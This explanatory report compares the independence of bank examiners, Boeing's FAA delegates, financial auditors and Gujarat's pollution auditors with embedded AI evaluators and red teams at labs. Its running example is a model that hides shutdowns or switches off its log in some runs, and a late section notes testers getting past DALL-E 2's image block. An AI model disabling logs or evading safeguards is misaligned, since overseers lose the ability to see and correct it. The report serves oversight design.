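### Examiners at large banks

Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can demand a bank's records and question its staff, and obstructing them is a federal crime. Those assigned to the largest banks read internal reports, meet managers regularly and look closely at one kind of risk at a time. When they find a weakness, they send the bank a formal notice called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank must respond. The Fed can then fine the bank, limit its growth or remove its executives. In 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing after the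 bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and it kept the limit for seven years.

Almost everything the examiners write is confidential, and the bank isn't allowed to publish it either. A lenient examination can therefore stay hidden until the bank gets into trouble. METR's freedom to publish its assessments of Anthropic lets the public see the kind of findings that bank supervision usually keeps confidential.

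Examiners at the big Wall Street banks work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which answers to the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington. Commercial banks elect six of the New York Fed's nine directors, though the directors have no say in the supervision of individual banks. Senior examiners generally switch to examining a different bank after three to five years. They can't own shares in the banks they examine, and since 2005 federal law has made them wait a year before taking a job at one.

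After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them inside the institution. His 2009 report criticised deference to the banks, and one interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report gave at least as much space to how the New York Fed treated its own staff. People told Beim that the search for consensus watered down findings and that they were afraid to contradict their superiors. "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you," another said.

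Unnamed employees gave these accounts after a disaster, when blaming the culture may have been easier than blaming themselves. But the accounts suggest that an examiner's willingness to challenge a bank depends on the examiner's own employer as well as on the bank. An evaluator who sits with developers all week and has a timid manager faces pressure from both. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up and to reward them for it.

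In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank dealt with conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public. In one, the senior Fed official at Goldman calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners raised the deal mildly with Goldman and afterwards discussed whether they had pushed too hard.

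The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts. A federal judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover breaches of Fed guidance. The judge didn't decide whose account was true. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley said he thought of a bank supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat.

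Part of this quarrel was over whether Goldman's written rules on conflicts of interest were a poor policy or no policy at all, and people could honestly disagree about that. A manager is also entitled to overrule a new examiner who has got something wrong, but the New York Fed had no way to do this that outsiders could check later. If a manager at an AI evaluator changes a finding from "significant" to "minor" over the objections of the person who ran the tests, a signed note recording the objection and the manager's reasons would make it much easier to tell whether the change was a correction or a favour to the developer.

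The Fed had begun making some changes before the recordings came out. From 2010 it shifted control over the largest banks from New York to a committee led from Washington, and its staff increasingly examined several banks on the same question at once. A team that has seen how five other banks handle conflicts depends less on the sixth bank's explanation. In 2016 the Fed also extended its one-year wait to more senior examiners. By then it had fined Goldman over a former New York Fed examiner who had joined the bank and obtained confidential supervisory information.

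These reforms reduced inspectors' divided loyalties more than their hesitation to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had powers that no AI evaluator has, but Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded that they had identified many of the bank's weaknesses without making it fix them fast enough.

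Bank examiners' powers also depend on politics. Orrick InfoBytes' *Prudential regulators testify before House Financial Services Committee* (2026) summarises a June hearing at which the heads of the bank regulators described their efforts to concentrate supervision on material financial risks. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who advises banks, had told a House hearing the year before that examiners now judge matters such as governance and the quality of management. She called these tasks highly discretionary and wanted examiners to be more accountable for how they do them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the opposite, and has called for regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticisms of banks. The two sides would treat Segarra's finding about conflicts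 of interest differently, because it concerned a policy rather than an immediate threat to Goldman's finances.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Since 2009, Boeing has had an employee unit that can approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 members when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX. They reviewed test plans, witnessed tests and signed statements that a part met the rules, often alongside their ordinary engineering work. Members could refuse to sign, and a refusal had legal force. In this respect they had more power than an embedded AI evaluator, although as employees they were closer to an internal red team.

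Boeing selected and paid the unit's members, and no limit on tenure comparable to the NRC's applied to them. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who reported to it directly. The unit's members reported to Boeing managers instead, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the whole unit. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

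Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Another authorised employee asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the question was not raised outside Boeing.

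The committee also obtained an internal survey from 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. An international panel of aviation regulators also reported signs of undue pressure in 2019. The survey doesn't link the pressure to MCAS, and people who felt pressured may have been more eager to answer, or more afraid to. Even so, it is rare for anyone to ask inspectors about pressure before a disaster, and Boeing had the answers about two years before the first crash. An AI developer could ask its red team the same two questions in an anonymous survey every few months, though the answers would need to reach somebody other than the managers applying the pressure.

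The authorised employees share the blame with others. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers didn't know. The House committee also described how FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart. As at Davis-Besse, some of the people who gave way worked for the regulator, at some distance from the engineers.

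Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Members of units like Boeing's remain on the manufacturer's payroll, but the FAA must now approve each one individually and assign FAA advisers to them. Members can speak to the agency directly, and a supervisor at the manufacturer who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

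The act also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with the unit, but that they could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The same threat could keep a company's red team from speaking freely if someone with an interest in the release date controls its members' raises.

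### What AI evaluators have and lack

Embedded AI evaluators have roughly the same access as a nuclear resident inspector. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and can redact only material in narrow categories agreed in advance.

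However, their findings are not binding. In the CNBC interviews that 凤凰网科技 summarises, Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models, accepts that evaluators have no veto. He thinks they can still force a company to make an informed decision before release. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, says the purpose of an audit is to subject a company to a verdict with consequences, and calls an audit that changes nothing "audit washing".

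Raji's standard is better for deciding whether to call embedded evaluators auditors. But Ziegler is right that information has some value on its own. At Boeing, the FAA's engineers mainly lacked knowledge of what MCAS could do, and an outsider who read the simulator results and was free to publish them might have changed the outcome. At Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisors had the information but hesitated to act. An embedded evaluator therefore helps more with a developer that hides failures than with one that acknowledges nine hidden shutdowns and releases the model anyway.

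Hill adds that examiners work under legal standards, while no rules define what happens after a serious finding about a frontier model. Tahyar's complaint about discretion suggests that the legal standards for bank examiners leave more undecided than Hill implies. Competence may be scarcer than rules. Christina Ho, a former member of the American board that oversees auditors, says that very few people can verify the AI systems themselves, rather than the paperwork about how a company built them. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had all the access they needed but lacked one piece of specialist knowledge.

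Legislation could supply some of what is missing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI and calls Anthropic's present steps voluntary. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. If a law required developers to host evaluators but let developers choose and dismiss them, it would repeat much of Boeing's arrangement before 2020, without giving the evaluators the power to refuse a signature.

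The table sets METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic beside the other three. "Has" and "lacks" refer to that arrangement.

| | Nuclear resident inspector | Fed examiner at a large bank | Boeing employee acting for the FAA | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Whatever plant employees can, by regulation | The bank's records and staff, by law | Their employer's work in their own field | Has access much like an employee's, but by agreement |
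| What they can compel | Nothing alone; the NRC can fine the owner or close the plant | A response to findings; the Fed can fine the bank, limit its growth or remove executives | Can refuse to approve a design or test | Lacks any power to compel |
| Who can remove them | The NRC | The Federal Reserve | Boeing; since the 2020 law, the FAA must approve each appointment | Lacks legal protection if Anthropic ends the voluntary access |
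| Who reviews their work | NRC managers, an inspector general and Congress's investigators | The Reserve Bank, the Board in Washington, an inspector general and Congress's investigators | Managers at Boeing and a small FAA office | Has readers who can criticise its reports; lacks an official reviewer |
| Limit on time in the post | Seven years | Generally three to five years for senior examiners | None comparable | Lacks almost any duty to rotate, according to Raji |
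| Whether the public sees findings | Mostly | No | No | Has the right to publish, with redactions |

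## Do rotation, random assignment and independent pay keep auditors critical?

Nuclear inspectors have to leave a plant after seven years, but evaluators at AI labs face almost no such requirement. The rationale for tenure limits is that closeness makes an overseer lenient and a newcomer will be stricter. Regulators can also keep the same overseers and change who chooses them, pays them and checks their work. The evidence for changing who chooses and pays overseers is stronger than the evidence for tenure limits, although the best of it comes from a single experiment on polluting factories in India.

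### The rules for financial auditors

Rotation means replacing an auditor after a fixed period. Some regulators require only the partner who leads the audit to hand over to a colleague, so the firm keeps the client, the files and most of the staff. Others require the client to change firms, so a competitor starts from scratch with its own staff.

A cooling-off period is a required wait before someone moves between an auditor and the organisation it audits. It deals with the temptation to go easy on a future employer, which tenure limits don't address. Rotation rules also include a separate wait before an auditor who has left can audit the same organisation again.

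The American rules below apply to listed companies and come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, and the SEC's rules under it. The European rules apply to listed companies, banks and insurers and come from a 2014 regulation and directive.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run for the lead partner | Five years, then five years off | Seven years, then three years off |
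| Longest run for the firm | No limit | Ten years, then four years off; a country may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly |
| Wait before taking a senior job at the client | One year, for members of the audit team who would oversee financial reporting | Two years, for lead partners who would join the management or board |

Before 2002, American lead audit partners could stay on a client's audit for seven years and return after two years away. The SEC also bars anyone who leaves a company for its audit firm from working on the audit of any period when they were still at the company.

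### Changing the partner

Some of the best evidence that changing audit partners helps comes from China, where researchers could study audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a client publishes its accounts. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

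Seeing the audit for the first time can explain why new partners make corrections, but it can't explain why departing partners do. Departing partners know that a colleague will soon read their files, and may prefer to fix a doubtful item before someone else finds it. If so, rotation has some of its benefit before anyone leaves.

*Quality audit* (2018), from the accountants' association ACCA, reports that the researchers found no evidence that final-year corrections were reversed the following year, as they might have been if new partners disagreed with their predecessors' judgements. This makes it more likely that the corrections were right, though their frequency doesn't show how much any of them mattered.

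American data on partner rotation are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used the audit regulator's confidential records on more than 3,300 companies between 2008 and 2014, covering 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. On average, audits did not get worse over a partner's five years, and the researchers found little sign that a new partner improved them. The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects.

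Companies did announce corrections to their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change of audit partner, which might mean that new partners were finding old mistakes.

The limit may still be useful despite these results. Lead partners were not supposed to stay beyond five years, so the study can't show what happens in year ten, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. American auditors also face a higher risk of lawsuits than most auditors, and a regulator inspects their work. AI evaluators face less of both pressures, so leniency might set in sooner among them.

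Audit hours also rose in the first year after a change of partner, while fees fell. The lead partner's hours jumped at smaller clients but not at large ones, where successors seem to have shadowed the departing partner for a while before taking over. An evaluator could arrange the same overlap at a lab if the lab's security rules let both people in at once.

Changing several senior people at once had larger effects. When a new review partner or senior manager arrived with the new lead partner, clients were more likely to correct their accounts, and auditors were more likely to report weaknesses in financial controls. The newcomers may have noticed problems their predecessors missed, but an audit firm may also replace most of a team because the client is already in trouble.

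About 38% of partner changes within a firm came before the limit. Some followed a retirement or promotion. The rest were more likely after a company had corrected its accounts or the regulator had found fault with the audit, so firms may have been removing partners who did poor work. But a client can also press a firm to replace a partner it finds awkward. For AI evaluators, a guaranteed minimum term may therefore matter as much as a maximum. A rule that everyone must leave after 18 months offers little protection if a lab can ask for a replacement a month after the report on the nine hidden shutdowns.

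*Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) describes partners who also avoided the limit by stepping aside voluntarily and later returning to the same client. The partners who took over after these changes did not do better audits. A rule for AI evaluators would need to count a return after a short break as part of the same posting.

### Changing the whole firm

Italy adopted mandatory audit firm rotation by decree in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. In the period researchers have studied, a company appointed an audit firm for three years and could reappoint it twice, so the firm had to leave after nine years. A large majority of companies kept their auditor for the full nine years.

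Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that newly appointed audit firms in Italy worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Despite the extra hours, the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation.

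In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied Italian listed companies from 1985 to 2004 and found that auditors became more cautious in their last three-year term. For example, companies recognised losses sooner. The auditor could not be reappointed after that term, so it had less reason to please the client.

Both teams found that audits were best late in the nine years, but their explanations lead to opposite policies. Regulators should let auditors stay longer if audits improve because auditors get to know the client, but should rule out reappointment from the start if audits improve because auditors have stopped hoping for another term. Italy ruled it out in 2006, when it replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment. If audits under the new rule are still weakest in the early years, the likelier cause is that auditors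 don't yet know the client well.

The Italian stock market regulator suspended partners it suspected of not properly applying auditing standards, and 58% of these penalties concerned auditors in their first three-year term. If the penalties were spread evenly over the nine years, about a third would fall in that term. The rate was lower in the second term, even though those auditors were still hoping for reappointment. This fits a lack of knowledge better than a wish to please the client.

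The European Union now requires companies to rotate both their audit partner and their audit firm. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, points out that two layers of rotation may bring in a new perspective more often and make outgoing auditors more critical, but may also give auditors less reason to learn about a client they will soon lose. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, reviewed several countries' experience and concluded that research had not shown that the benefits of mandatory rotation outweigh its drawbacks.

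Replacing a whole evaluation organisation at an AI lab would probably be more disruptive than replacing an audit firm. A new audit firm already knows the format of the accounts and the rules for preparing them. A new evaluator would have to learn the lab's internal tools and monitoring systems, and might not know that the logging program used to crash during training. It would then rely more than its predecessor did on the developers' explanation of the nine shutdowns.

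### Inspectors who return and supervisors who alternate

Brands that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check working conditions against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when members had been to the factory before, when they were less experienced or less trained, when they were all male, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

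The result on return visits fits the theory that familiarity makes auditors lenient, but a factory may also have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems found on the first. Likewise, suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those that don't. The finding on experience is a reason not to rotate auditors too fast. If returning auditors are lenient and inexperienced auditors miss things, the best replacement is an experienced auditor who is new to the factory. AI evaluation has few experienced auditors who are new to the developer they would assess.

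Rotation can also mean that two overseers take turns. American law requires federal and state supervisors to alternate at fixed intervals at many banks, so researchers can compare how each treats the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans when federal supervisors were in charge, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

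Agarwal and colleagues explain the gap by state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and by differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. That finding somewhat weakens the case for cooling-off periods, but it comes from one group of regulators and doesn't rule out the problem elsewhere.

Alternation exposed the difference between lenient and strict supervisors, but it didn't make the lenient ones strict. The researchers warn that inconsistent oversight can delay corrective action, because a bank that has just had a severe review can expect a milder one next time. Alternating two evaluators at one AI lab might reveal a similar gap, but the lab would probably release new models between turns, and those could also change the grades. Giving both evaluators the same 20 findings and comparing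 their grades would be more reliable.

### A team of six

Rotating evaluators brings in fresh eyes but loses knowledge, and how far these conflict depends largely on whether everyone leaves at once. Suppose a lab hosts six evaluators who serve 18 months each. Their terms could be staggered, so that two leave and two arrive every six months, or all six could arrive and leave together.

| | Staggered team: months served by each pair | Average | Team that leaves together: months served by all six | Average |
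|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6, before any change | 6, 12, 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Month 6, after the change | 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Month 12, before any change | 6, 12, 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Month 12, after the change | 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Month 18, before any change | 6, 12, 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Month 18, after the change | 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The staggered team's average tenure climbs from 6 months to 12 and drops back, while the other team's climbs from 0 to 18 and drops back. Both climb at a steady pace, so both average 9 months over the long run.

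Even at its least experienced, the staggered team has two people who have spent at least a year at the lab. The team that leaves together has nobody with six months' experience for a third of the time, and on its first day nobody has any. If the report of the nine shutdowns came up in that first week, the developers would be the only people in the building who knew the history of the logging program.

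Staggering has a drawback too, because old judgements last longer. Suppose the whole team agrees at some random moment that the shutdowns are a minor issue. The last person involved in that decision leaves the staggered team 12 to 18 months later, or 15 months on average, compared with an average of nine months in the other team. Newcomers to the staggered team also learn the job from the people who made the decision. To get an independent view, the team could have each new pair grade a sample of old findings before showing them the original grades.

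European law already requires audit firms to rotate senior audit staff gradually, as individuals, instead of replacing the whole team. To stagger departures, an AI lab that starts with six newcomers would have to give two of them a term of 6 months and two a term of 12.

The 18-month term is only an assumption, and it is short by the standards of other industries. In Italy, audits were weaker for three years after a change of firm, twice as long as these evaluators would serve. The American partners did better in their first year, probably in part because colleagues who knew the client stayed. AI labs replace their models every few months, so detailed knowledge of one model soon loses its value, though knowledge of the lab's tools and staff lasts longer. Nobody seems to have measured how long an evaluator takes to learn a lab well enough to question what its developers say.

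### The experiment in Gujarat

Rotation doesn't change an auditor's wish to win the next client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that showed this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

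Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

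- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

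Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney gases). The repeat readings showed that 59% of the plants were over the limit. The auditors had tried only to make the plants look legal, and most of their readings fell just under the limit.

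| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found on the repeat visit | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as legal under the old system and about 5 under the new one. Auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the repeat visits found there.

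The same audit firms reported more accurately when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so better auditors did not cause the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When each firm was compared only with itself, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants, but for air pollutants it was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report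 put those plants at the most risk.

A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

### Why no single part gets the credit

All the plants in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues explain why some parts probably don't work on their own. If plants choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business, even if the fee comes from a central fund. A plant can secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor for a good report if nobody repeats the readings. An honest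 auditor loses money if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

There is weaker evidence on two individual parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat visits. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but it did not jump at the other plants. Paying for accuracy therefore seems to have helped, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check.

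The auditors' reports were already more accurate in the first year, before the bonus. Random assignment, flat pay and repeat visits therefore did some good together, but nobody knows how much each contributed. A government that adopted only the cheapest of them could not be sure it would work.

This success seems to conflict with the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in which advisers on a fixed fee still leaned towards their clients. The results probably differ because the two studies dealt with different kinds of bias. Reporting a reading that nobody took is deliberate, and people stop doing it when they no longer gain from it. The advisers sincerely believed their estimates, so changing their pay did less. The trial still gives some reason for optimism about unconscious bias, because the auditors had long depended on the plants they inspected, yet many of them reported accurately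 under the new rules.

No one has accused the leading AI evaluators of inventing test results, so a similar package would probably improve their reports by much less than 80%. Their work is also harder to repeat. Two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but if a model really switches off its log in 4.5% of runs, a second batch of 200 runs would usually produce about 4 to 15 cases. An evaluator who reported nine could therefore look inaccurate by chance. A second team could avoid this by recounting from the original 200 transcripts. It could also assign its own severity grade, but a disagreement over whether the behavior was "significant" wouldn't show which team was right.

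### Who would choose and pay an AI auditor?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a fund like Gujarat's. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could randomly assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified organisations.

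Assigning auditors at random removes the reward for leniency, but it also removes a reward for good work, since a careful auditor gets no more business than a careless one. That makes repeat checks more important. Evaluators paid from a central fund would still depend on the lab for access, whereas the pollution auditors in Gujarat only needed to reach a plant's drain and chimney.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods in both directions between industry and audit roles. The main argument for making evaluators wait before joining a lab is that it makes the job a more distant reward. The wait is hard on evaluators in AI, where a year away from frontier models is a long time and the labs pay very well. Evaluation organizations would have to pay departing staff for that year or accept that some candidates will never apply.

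For people moving the other way, from a lab to an evaluator, the SEC's approach may be enough. Under it, a former developer would stay off any evaluation of models that the lab trained while they worked there. They could not judge their own logging program, but the evaluator could still use their knowledge on other evaluations. The rule would not prevent them from identifying with the lab.

A short wait also can't undo a long friendship. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, joined the company from Arthur Andersen in 1991, ten years before Enron collapsed. The one-year wait that Congress introduced after the collapse would have run out in the early 1990s.

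### Too few people to rotate

These measures all need enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well. OpenAI named only four outside groups for its first embedded assessments. If two of four qualified organisations had a conflict of interest with a particular lab, only two would be left for random assignment.

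Waiting periods make the shortage worse. Suppose five labs host six evaluators each for 18 months at a time. If evaluators can go straight from one lab to the next, 30 people can fill the 30 posts. If they have to wait a year between labs, each cycle takes 30 months, and the same posts need 50 people. Evaluators could do other work while they wait, such as checking a colleague's grades, but somebody would still have to find and train the extra 20.

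Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without lowering quality, among the field's most urgent challenges. When Illinois was considering a law to require audits, the technology trade group CCIA objected that no credible independent audit ecosystem existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). That may be true, but few firms will train auditors before there is demand for them, and a law that requires audits from a set date gives firms a reason to do so.

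### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California's law nor New York's requires them. The Illinois act covers developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's safety requirements, including a duty to follow its own published safety framework.

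Under the act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act's definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether large amounts of free model access would count. The auditor must have access to the technical expertise the work needs, and its report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

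The Illinois audit provisions don't limit how many years an auditor may serve or require a cooling-off period. An evaluator could audit the same lab every year and hire the lab's staff, or lose its own staff to the lab, as long as it disclosed any conflict. Of the two systems in Gujarat, the one that failed looks more like the Illinois arrangement.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
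|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a set rate with a later bonus for accuracy | The developer, but never according to the result |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, under the audit provisions |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | The same; the experiment lasted two years | None in the audit provisions |

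The comparison is somewhat unfair to Illinois. Its auditors will sign reports that the public can at least partly read, and a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a false report than an obscure firm in Gujarat did. The ban on payment by result also removes the crudest incentive. But auditors still have a reason to write a good report if the developer would replace them the next year over a bad one.

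Outsiders may not easily notice if that happens. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

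The emergency management agency must publish a report every year from January 2029, including any changes it recommends to the act. By then, most large developers should have been through one audit. To find out whether the auditors were lenient, the agency would need a second team to repeat a sample of those audits with the same access. Lawmakers would first have to give the agency that power.

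## What makes internal red teams heard or ignored?

The Illinois audits will be annual, but an internal red team works alongside developers all year and often finds a failure first. Because its members are employees, they rarely have to negotiate for access. They can be less sure that anyone will act on what they find. Microsoft and OpenAI have described how they organise this work, and two groups of researchers have interviewed people who do it.

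### Who sets the scope and who fixes the failure

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team works, drawing on the more than 80 operations it had carried out by October 2024. Testers start from the harm a product could do in the setting where people will use it, and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They only identify risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

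In one operation, the red team found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated component. An attacker could have reached Microsoft's internal systems by uploading a specially made video file. The people running the service updated the component and isolated it from the network.

It helped that this was an ordinary security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain such flaws, and grade them with little argument. Harmful model behaviour is harder to convey to developers, because it may appear only sometimes and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. If a model hides a shutdown in 4.5% of runs, a developer who repeats the task ten times has about a 63% chance of never seeing it. A red team is therefore harder to dismiss if it sends all 200 runs than if it sends one alarming transcript, which may make it look careless.

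According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. They know how the company developed the model and see the early results before anyone else. Outside experts can then broaden the range of tests. Testers may get an early version of the model without safeguards, a later one with some safeguards, or the finished product. Early tests leave more time to change the model, but the results may no longer apply once it has changed.

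After testing, OpenAI staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. A finding can therefore stall before anybody disputes it. For example, if no policy forbids a model from switching off its log, someone at the company has to decide that doing so is a problem.

Some findings did lead to changes. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 got past its block on sexual images by asking for things that looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, and OpenAI built safeguards and automated tests for this. An automated test can keep checking for a problem after the person who found it has moved to another project. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) describes a similar use of findings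 at Microsoft, where weekly red-team sprints supplied examples for larger sets of measurements. Microsoft calls red teaming a first step, followed by other work to measure and manage risk.

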